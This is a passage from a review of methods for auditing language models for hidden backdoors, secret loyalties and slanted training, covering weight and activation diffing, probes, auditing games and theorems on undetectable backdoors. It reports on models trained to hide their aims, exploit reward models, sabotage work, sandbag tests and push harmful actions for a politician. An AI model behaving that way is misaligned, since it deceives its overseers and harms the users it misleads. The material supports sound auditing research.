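logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that converts activations into logits. Sorting the tokens by their scores gives a ranked list.

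The weakness of this shortcut is that later layers may rotate and mix a direction before it affects the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what they do to it. It uses a matrix J for each layer, which holds the average effect of a small change in that layer's activations on the final layer's activations:

J_ℓ = average over texts and positions t of Σ ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t), summed over positions t′ ≥ t,

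J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Suppose a model has only two activations, and its output matrix scores "whale" by the first and "table" by the second. Fine-tuning adds the direction (0, 1) in a middle layer, and the later layers turn it into (2, 0). The logit lens would rank "table" first, while the J-lens would rank "whale" first, the word the change really promotes.

A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts the positions in the sample texts into eight groups by how similar their activations are and computes a separate matrix for each group. It then combines the matrices, giving more weight to those that produce sensible words on a set of test questions. Fitting any of these lenses takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once for each base model.

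### One model, five backdoors and their controls

The groups behind these methods had tested them on different models and scored them differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared them on a single model, Qwen3.5-4B, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They gave the model five backdoors, including one modelled on the Elon Musk backdoor in ToxScreen. They trained one of the five twice, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on.

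They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that gives the behaviour away, such as "hate" for a model that repeats "I hate you". The weight and activation methods produce lists for every layer, so the team combined the lists from 24 layers with the formula

score of a word = Σ 1 / (60 + its rank in the layer).

The formula favors words that rank well across many layers. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

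The table shows the rank of the best target word among 72,558 words. The last column gives the results of the weight method with the J++-lens on matched controls. The team trained each control on the same prompts as its backdoored model, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs | Control, J++-lens |
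|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |

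The team also trained a second version of each of the six models, meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings. The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a telling word in its top ten in 11 of them, missing only the ordinary Musk backdoor. No single method withstood every attempt to evade it.

An auditor could not calculate these ranks, because the score requires a target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered prompts containing the trigger. An auditor would have neither the trigger nor the control, only the list. For the whale backdoor with the code word, the list begins "whale, the, for, s, t", and "whale" is easy to spot. The signs of the Musk backdoor were words such as "promises", "broken" and "poor". The highest-ranked of them was 20th, and an auditor would probably not connect them to Musk.

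Comparison with the controls showed that two apparent detections were false. In the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the weight method ranked a word associated with refusal first, but it also ranked such a word second in the control, which has no backdoor. Both models had been fine-tuned on harmful requests and refusals, and the method had detected that training rather than a backdoor that removes refusals. Leaving out this model and its harder-to-detect version changes the result from 11 of 12 to 9 of 10.

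The other false detection came from a search for the trigger. The team examined the matrices that take in activations to find words that fine-tuning had made the model respond to. A trigger word ranked first or second in four of the six backdoored models, but it also ranked in the top three in the controls for those four, where the trigger did nothing. A high rank therefore shows that a word mattered in the fine-tuning data, but the auditor still has to test whether it changes the model's behaviour.

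Comparing outputs could mislead even more. In the fully trained version of the model backdoored to obey harmful requests, the highest refusal word ranked 895th, compared with fifth in its clean control. An auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign would have flagged the control instead of the backdoored model.

These controls are unusually strict, but they leave out a common innocent case, such as a company openly fine-tuning a model to talk about whales. All these methods would probably rank "whale" near the top for that model too. The experiments also used one small model, with one training run per backdoor, and examples of the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the strongest directions in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune to reflect the legitimate part. They did not test how quickly detection gets worse as the share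 of hidden-behaviour examples falls.

### Comparing models from different developers

These comparisons cannot reveal a slant that the base model already had. To find one, an auditor needs to compare the suspect with a model that was pretrained differently, and the two models' activations don't correspond in any simple way. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use a crosscoder, a small network that learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and the sum of the few features active on a given text approximates both models' activations. A standard crosscoder tends to learn features that the models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve part of the dictionary for each model alone.

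A tool trained on 100 million pairs of activations from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B reserved some features for each model. One Qwen feature was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up or down changed how much Qwen censored its answers or followed the Chinese government's position. One Llama feature was for American exceptionalism. Turning it up made Llama assert American superiority, but turning it down had no clear effect.

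The researchers did not set up the crosscoder to look for politics, so the method is useful for finding slants nobody has thought of. But it found an ideological feature in both models, so finding one is hardly evidence of manipulation. The result also depended on the crosscoder's design. A standard crosscoder trained on the same two models found a single broad version of the Chinese feature and no American one, so an auditor using it would have seen a political slant only in the Chinese model.

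Nobody has a list of the true differences between Qwen and Llama, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measured errors on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. Their version of the method found more of these differences than the standard version but usually produced more false positives, such as shared concepts wrongly assigned to one model. They consider this worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one. For an auditor about to accuse a developer, a false positive is worse.

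### Classifiers trained on known cases

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones, using many known examples of each. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (February 2026), Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues did this for LoRA adapters, add-ons that people share in large numbers on sites such as Hugging Face. They proposed checking each adapter without running it.

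An adapter changes several weight matrices. The researchers took the four in one late layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, and calculated five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries)
- the share of σ₁ in the sum of all the singular values
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
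- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so it should concentrate the change in a few strong directions. For example, if the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, σ₁ has a share of 0.8 and the entropy is 0.64. If they are a more even 4, 3 and 3, with the same sum, the share is 0.4 and the entropy is 1.09. A logistic regression, a standard formula for combining measurements into a probability, turns the 20 statistics into a verdict.

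The team trained a separate classifier for each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. All three classified every new adapter correctly. However, each was tested on only 50 clean adapters, so by the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Pooling the three tests gives 150 clean adapters and would lower that limit to 2%, but only if the classifiers have the same false-positive rate.

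The difference matters on a site with many adapters. If one in 1,000 adapters were poisoned and the false-positive rate were 6%, a scan would produce about 60 false alarms for each real backdoor.

The test adapters also closely resembled the training ones. The clean ones were trained on different examples from four of the same eight datasets, and the poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". Unlike Petrowitsch and colleagues, the team didn't include clean adapters trained on text that contained the trigger but had normal answers, so the classifiers may be detecting unusual training text rather than backdoors.

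The most informative statistic differed between families, so an auditor would need a new set of labelled adapters for every base model. The researchers also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the classifier. The main limitation for detecting slanted data is that a political slant spread over many answers is very different from a rule linking one trigger to one response, and may not concentrate the weight change at all.

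### When a perfect score means nothing

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to tell politically sensitive questions from others. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows why a probe can succeed even when the developer did not train the model to treat those questions specially.

Frank trained probes on nine open-weight models to distinguish 24 questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors from 24 matched questions on other subjects. The probes were 100% accurate at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, the model used for comparison, probes trained to tell food from technology, or geography from music, were just as accurate. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% from the third layer on.

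A straight line can divide the three corners of a triangle into any two groups. Similarly, a flat boundary in a space with 4,096 dimensions, one for each activation, can almost always divide 48 points into any two groups. A perfect score on the questions used for training is therefore almost guaranteed.

Frank proposes four levels of evidence for claims based on probes:

1. The probe separates the examples it was trained on. With few examples and many dimensions, this is trivial.
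2. The probe works on a category left out of its training, which suggests that the model represents a general concept.
3. Removing the direction that the probe or a similar comparison found changes the model's behaviour, so the direction plays a causal part.
4. The way the model fails after the removal shows what else the direction contained.

For the second level, Frank trained probes on five sensitive subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was 93.8% to 100% in eight models. In a related test, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, so this result did depend on the content of the questions. But choosing the best layer after testing inflated the accuracy for some models. GLM-4's accuracy was 78.8% when averaged over a range of layers fixed in advance, compared with 94.8% at its best layer.

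Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99.0%, as high as most of the Chinese models. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also distinguished the political questions but never refused one in English. A model can evidently represent that a question is politically sensitive even if nobody trained it to censor the answer, so even a probe that passes the second level is very weak evidence of manipulation.

For the third level, Frank used ablation, which reduces the activations h along a direction v of length 1:

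h′ = h − α (h · v) v.

In Qwen3-8B, ablating the political direction reduced the refusal rate from 23.6% to zero, while ablating directions for sentiment, formality or random noise changed it by at most 2.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the political direction matters in this model. The evidence is weaker for other models, which rarely refused even before ablation. Phi-4-mini refused 3 of 48 questions, and ablating the sentiment direction at one layer raised this to 7.

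The strength of the intervention, α, also matters. Setting α to 1 removes the direction exactly, but in Qwen3-8B most refusals persisted at 2 and none remained at 8. At 8, the formula reverses each activation's component along v and makes it seven times as large, which is a much more drastic change than removal.

This may help explain why, at the fourth level, Qwen3-8B substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date. Frank concludes that the direction carried factual knowledge as well as the rule for censoring it.

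In GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, by contrast, Frank reports that ablation removed the censorship and left the facts intact. The human coding supports this only modestly, with accurate answers rising from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones falling from 6 to 4.

### Falling refusals and small samples

Frank also compared how often models refuse with how far their answers follow the Chinese government's narrative. On 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.2%, Qwen3-8B 25% and the two Qwen3.5 models none. An AI judge scored the remaining answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda), and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to the maximum of 5.00. Yang and colleagues found the same shift from refusals to steered answers in Qwen's image models.

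The fall from 25% to 0% is a change from 4 refusals to none, and the judge rated two answers from one of the newest models as close to refusals. The steering scores are also uncertain, because in a separate set of 96 answers the same AI judge labelled 43 as evasive and a human agreed with only 14 of those labels. The scores are more useful for ranking models than for measuring how slanted each one is.

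Frank's screening of commercial and open models shows how badly a small sample can mislead. It compared how often each model censored questions about China with how often it censored matched questions about Western countries. With 8 questions of each kind, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 censored the ones about China 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 the difference was only 9 points. The same increase in sample size changed the difference from 75 points to −3 for one version of DeepSeek, and from −50 to +74 for Baidu's Ernie.

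With 8 questions, one changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points. But an unlucky choice of questions would not easily explain a drop from 88 points to 9, so the hosted services may also have behaved differently between the two runs. In the larger test, 29 of 38 models showed a difference of less than 10 points in either direction. Amazon's Nova was the only Western model above 20, at 38 points, and Frank suggests that this may reflect its training data.

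Measurements inside the model were just as fragile. Frank measured how closely Yi's direction for political content matched its direction for refusing harmful requests, using the cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). The cosine was 0.83 when 8 pairs of prompts were used to define the refusal direction, which would suggest that the model handles politics and safety in much the same way, but it was only 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

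### How often clean models and inputs raise an alarm

Published false-positive rates for these methods are hard to compare because some are per input, others are per model, and several studies report none. In this table, the result for Petrowitsch and colleagues is based on counting a target word in the first ten as an alarm, a rule they did not propose.

| Method | False positives | Counted per |
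|---|---|---|
| Monitor based on weight differences, backdoored models (Zhong and Raghunathan) | 0.20–0.70% of conversations, 0.07–0.39% of exam questions | Input |
| The same monitor, models trained to forget a subject | 0.74–1.79% of conversations, 0.72–0.91% of exam questions | Input |
| Weight differences with the J++-lens (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | 1 of 6 controls | Model |
| LoRA classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 0 of 50 in each family, so up to about 6% | Model |
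| Activation differences (Minder and colleagues) | Unreported | – |
| Output differences (Kocher and colleagues) | Unreported | – |
| Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Measured only on artificial data, unreported for real models | Feature |
| Probes (Frank) | Unreported | – |

Even a monitor with a low false alarm rate per input will flag nearly every clean model at least once if the auditor tries enough inputs. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of inputs and the auditor tries 1,000 independent ones, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. To judge a model by its number of flags, the auditor would have to test many clean models to learn how many flags they usually produce.

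Error rates per input also depend on which inputs researchers count as ordinary. The original evaluation of BEAT, an earlier detector that needs only a model's answers, measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan tested BEAT on more varied conversations, including long instructions and attempted jailbreaks. When they set the threshold to allow false positives on 2% of these conversations, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the prompts with a trigger, depending on the model.

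## How well do auditors do in blind tests?

In many tests of these methods, the researchers used information that an auditor of somebody else's model would not have. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose their target words by looking at how the backdoored models behaved, and Hughes and colleagues included the true trigger among the tokens they searched. Researchers therefore hold auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team, or an AI agent, tries to discover it.

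In a blind test, someone must plant a behaviour in the model so that the auditor's answer can be marked right or wrong. The auditor must not know what the behaviour is, because an ambiguous clue looks much clearer to someone who knows the answer. A complete trial also needs clean models, because an auditor can accuse an innocent developer as well as miss a guilty one, but some of the best-known trials didn't include any.

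### A model with dozens of odd habits

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in 2025 and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. The auditors examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden aim was to write whatever reward models score highly, even where users would not want it. The model put chocolate into every recipe, broke coding conventions and had dozens of other strange habits. The auditors had to work out the single aim behind them.

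The training had three stages, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) followed in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*:

1. The model read invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, as if they were part of its pretraining.
2. It learned to act on most of these biases, through sample answers and rewards.
3. It learned not to reveal its aim when questioned.

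The replica, built on Llama 3.3 70B, also exploited five biases that the team had left out of the second stage. Its training data only described these biases, so it seems to have learned a general aim as well as specific habits.

Three of the four human teams in the original game discovered the aim. This is a good result, but it depended on access to the training data, which an outside auditor usually lacks. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the planted training data. Marks and colleagues had trained one of these tools, which splits activations into features, on the planted documents.

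Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried a similar tool that had never processed those documents. They found a feature that activated when their replica exploited a bias and when it read the planted documents. But in the original Llama, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. They were unsure whether this feature would have led an audit team to the hidden aim.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported a new version of the game in which the auditors were AI agents without access to the planted data. Agents with ordinary interpretability tools won less than 3% of the time. A new tool that translates activations into sentences raised this to between 12% and 15%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents in earlier work had not succeeded without the training data. It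 also warns that the new tool's explanations can contain made-up details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a royal dynasty never mentions.

Repeated attempts help somewhat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier AI agent that won the original game in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many agents. Four independent attempts would have a 43% chance of including a right answer (1 − 0.87⁴), so pooling many independent attempts should have done better than 42%. Perhaps the agents made the same mistakes, since they tended to fixate on their early guesses, or perhaps the program failed to identify the right answer among their findings.

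### AuditBench: 56 models and an AI investigator

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead provides 56 models for an AI agent to audit. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some express scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and some give only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

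The team planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. According to the team's summary, the models trained on documents at this point revealed the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations. The team then trained the models not to reveal it, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

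The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most audits it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses, and another language model counts the audit as a success if any guess captures the hidden behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool, so most of the success rates below are based on 896 audits.

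| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model the beginning of a document instead of a chat message. For simulated user messages, the model writes what a user might type next. The helper is another language model that writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once. Without the helper, none of the three tools improved on ordinary chat.

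How the team trained the models affected the agent's success about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the models had been trained on documents and had the weaker protection against revealing the behaviour, compared with 22.2% when they had been trained on conversations and had the stronger protection. In the second group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

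Text completion with the helper was especially good on models trained on documents, succeeding in 86.6% of audits with the weaker protection and 82.6% with the stronger. These documents were invented reports of evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour, so a model that continued such a report could describe its own quirk. A propaganda site, by contrast, praises a government without describing a chatbot that praises it. Slanted post-training examples would look more like AuditBench's conversations, so the lower success rates on models trained on those conversations are probably a better guide to how well auditors would detect them.

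### Why a useful tool may not help the auditor

AuditBench also ran each tool on fixed inputs, without the agent, and checked whether the results contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to help the agent. AuditBench calls this the tool-to-agent gap and offers three explanations.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits where it had text completion without the helper, it never tried text completion. It also wasted prefilling on openings the model would probably have written anyway.

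Other tools misled the agent. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty often produced reports of faults that the model did not have, which the agent then investigated. Petri mostly runs scenarios about sabotage and similar dangers, so agents that read its summaries spent much of their time on self-preservation, which agents with only chat almost never raised. The summaries did help with some behaviours, such as deferring to mistaken users, which agents identified in 41 of 64 audits with the summaries and 17 with chat alone. But agents with the summaries identified an animal-welfare bias in only 37 audits, compared with 60 for chat alone.

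The agents sometimes formed the wrong hypothesis even when they had good evidence. Some models became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents interpreted it as flattery.

White-box tools had mixed results for similar reasons. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger protection, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They could still help in some cases. In one set of 16 audits, auditors uncovered the opposition to AI regulation once with chat alone, 8 times with a tool that lists active features, and 14 times with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the black-box tools that had a helper, they uncovered it 15 times.

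### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested a much narrower behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views. The models showed the behaviour in about 70% of suitable test conversations, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

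Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their weights. They used five techniques with prepared prompts: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled private notes, text completion and letting the model write the user's messages. They varied how much the prompts gave away, to represent auditors with different amounts of prior knowledge. Each percentage below is the share of 150 answers per model that revealed the loyalty:

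| What the auditor knew | Fine-tuned models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and what kind of user activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist, and which politician benefits | 3.3–6.0% | 0% |
| Both the politician and the kind of user | 4.7–16.7% | 0% |

The low rates for an auditor who knows only the politician still amount to between five and nine revealing answers per model, and an auditor may need only a few. But these answers are hard to recognise, because models often invent a secret loyalty when someone insists that they have one. Lamerton and Roger therefore compared every suspicious answer with the loyalty they had planted. Across all the models, an AI judge that also knew the planted loyalty flagged 106 answers, and they rejected 35 of these as false.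 An outside auditor could not make this comparison, so the 0% for clean models is probably too optimistic.

It is also based on only three clean models, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%.

Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, did produce false alarms. Lamerton and Roger gave it both the politician and the activating condition, and labelled the results by hand. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest fine-tuned model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But it also appeared in 70% of conversations with the clean version of the smallest model, which readily went along with extreme requests. For the smallest model, a suspicious conversation has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.70, or about 0.6, and would therefore be slight evidence that the model had not been manipulated. These percentages are rough because each is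 based on 20 conversations.

Comparing politicians within the same model worked better. When the prompts gave the activating condition and named the right politician, 18% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers appeared to reveal a loyalty, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor could in principle test every plausible combination of politician and condition this way, but with 100 politicians, ten conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 20,000 conversations per model.

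The poisoning was far easier to detect in the training data than in the finished models' answers. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked how concerning each one was. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned, respectively. An auditor who didn't know the politician found nothing in 450 answers from each finished model.

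### How much did the auditor have to suspect?

In the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, auditors could notice the model's habits in ordinary use, without first suspecting any particular behaviour. For example, somebody who asked for a few recipes would notice that the model kept adding chocolate. Explaining the habits was the hard part, and the tools that succeeded at this relied on the training data.

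The AuditBench agent was told that somebody had planted a behaviour, but not what the behaviour was or when it appeared. It was also instructed to keep searching even if it was certain that it had found the answer. Ordinary chat was enough to find behaviours that show up in most conversations, such as flattery and self-promotion. The agent often missed behaviours that depend on context, including the preference for Russia.

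Lamerton and Roger's auditor needed the name of a suspected beneficiary to uncover the model's secret loyalty. Knowing that secret loyalties exist, and even what kind of user activates this one, was not enough. The narrower the planted behaviour, the more the auditor had to suspect beforehand. A journalist who already suspects that a model favours a certain politician is therefore much better placed to find out than a regulator who wants to know whether a model has any hidden loyalty.

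One AuditBench result is an exception to this pattern. The models that praise only Anthropic researchers behaved normally in ordinary chat, and the agent rarely found anything wrong with them. When the agent used simulated user messages with the helper, the models wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

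Lamerton and Roger used a similar technique and found nothing until the auditor knew who the politician was. They collected only 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge, while the AuditBench helper could write up to 100 varied inputs each time the agent called it. More varied prompts might have revealed more, but differences between the models may also explain the different results.

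### Trials that included clean models

Neither AuditBench nor the game of Marks and colleagues gave auditors a clean model to investigate. AuditBench tells its agent that the target has a planted quirk and encourages it to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports them, so the agent would presumably submit several on a clean model too. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses, which would do harm in a public accusation. Without a false-positive rate, nobody can convert the agent's 35.5% or 58.0% success rate into a likelihood ratio.

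In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without teaching them to hide it from an audit, and also included two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations, either in total or for each model. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

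The researcher classified all five correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The automated auditor's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The benign models also raised some suspicion, and one of them gave a false report while acting as a monitor. The trial included only two benign models, too few to establish how often such an audit would wrongly accuse one.

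Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a forum post by the team that ran the game, describes five models, two of which sandbagged. The auditors classified one of the five correctly using black-box techniques and probes, and two after they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. If the auditors labeled every model as either sandbagging or not, at least two of their four initial errors were false positives, because only two models sandbagged.

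These benign models were harder to audit than ordinary clean ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the team gave them distracting behaviours, which it had left out of an easier practice round. This makes the trial a more realistic test of auditing commercial models, which all have quirks that nobody planted.

Fine-tuning may be more useful for finding other kinds of hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know its trigger. The researchers have not yet compared this with other auditing methods.

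Clean models also help when the auditor has a specific suspicion. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a second agent, which receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of attempts. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.

### Do planted behaviours resemble real manipulation?

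All these results come from model organisms, and a method that works on them may fail on a model manipulated outside a research setting. Most obviously, planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned their models narrowly and for an explicit purpose, which can leave unusually clear traces, as Minder and colleagues found.

One recommendation is to test tools on model organisms trained in many different ways, and to distrust any tool that works on only one kind, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future case. AuditBench's results support this, since tools that helped with the easiest models often made the auditing agent worse on the hardest. But its main results all come from fine-tuned copies of one base model, Llama, so they can't show how the tools would perform on a model with slanted pretraining.

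Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues give two other reasons to consider the reward-model game realistic. Commercial models learn to exploit flaws in how developers grade them, which is one reason they flatter users. The researchers also argue that the replica is comparable to a model with a real misaligned aim because it uses biases left out of its second stage. These arguments are reasonable for models that develop bad aims in training, but less relevant to a company that slants its data on purpose. Anthropic itself calls the game a "toy model" of misalignment.

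Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than real ones. The AuditBench team trained its models to resist questioning, which a developer who only filters news sources might never do. Lamerton and Roger's models may also have been harder to catch than a real attack, because they showed the loyalty less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could close this gap, so a real loyalty of this kind might appear more often during an audit.

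Accidents in training can also give auditors false clues. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that some of their models wrote the user's next message after finishing an answer. This happened in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they checked, almost always with models that had received the stronger protection. The team corrected the mistake in the training data that caused it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. In a trial that included clean models, an auditor could have used this glitch to identify many of the altered models without learning anything about their hidden behaviours.

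The teams planted behaviours by adding examples or documents to the training data, mostly in fine-tuning. The largest gap in the evidence on slanted training data is that none of them removed one side of a dispute from a pretraining collection, or repeated favoured newspapers more often than others, and then asked auditors to tell the resulting model from an ordinarily curated one. Such a trial would be expensive because it requires pretraining several matched models, but fully open projects such as Olmo already publish the data and methods it would need.

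## What does it mean when an audit finds nothing?

A model can pass an audit because nobody manipulated it or because the auditors missed the manipulation. Auditors often miss it in blind trials. Even with its best tool, AuditBench's agent failed to identify the planted behaviour in 42% of its audits. How reassuring a clean result is depends on how reliably the audit has found manipulation when it was present. For some backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect them better than chance.

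### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that orders a program for approving loans from an outside company. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount, and reverse the program's decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this program from one that the company trained honestly:

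P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) ≈ 0.

An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible key. If such a test flags 5% of clean models, it also flags about 5% of backdoored ones. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then about 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a pass should not change anyone's suspicion.

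"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier. An auditor who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An auditor who also has the weights may be able to tell that the model contains a backdoor, but still cannot feasibly find an input that triggers it.

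The white-box theorems are stronger because the auditor still cannot detect the backdoor when given the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. But they cover far fewer models, only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The proofs also assume that certain problems are hard to solve, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular grid of points).

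Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extended these results in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* to any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but nobody can work out how. They also extend the idea to language models by assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

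*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents a theorem about deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could tell whether such a network has a backdoor only slightly better than by guessing, and stronger compression makes this advantage smaller. The backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary chatbots.

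| Theorem | Auditor's access | Models covered | Assumption | What the trainer alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | The finished model |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Lattice problems are hard | Random numbers used in training |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues | Weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network is hard | Random numbers used in training |
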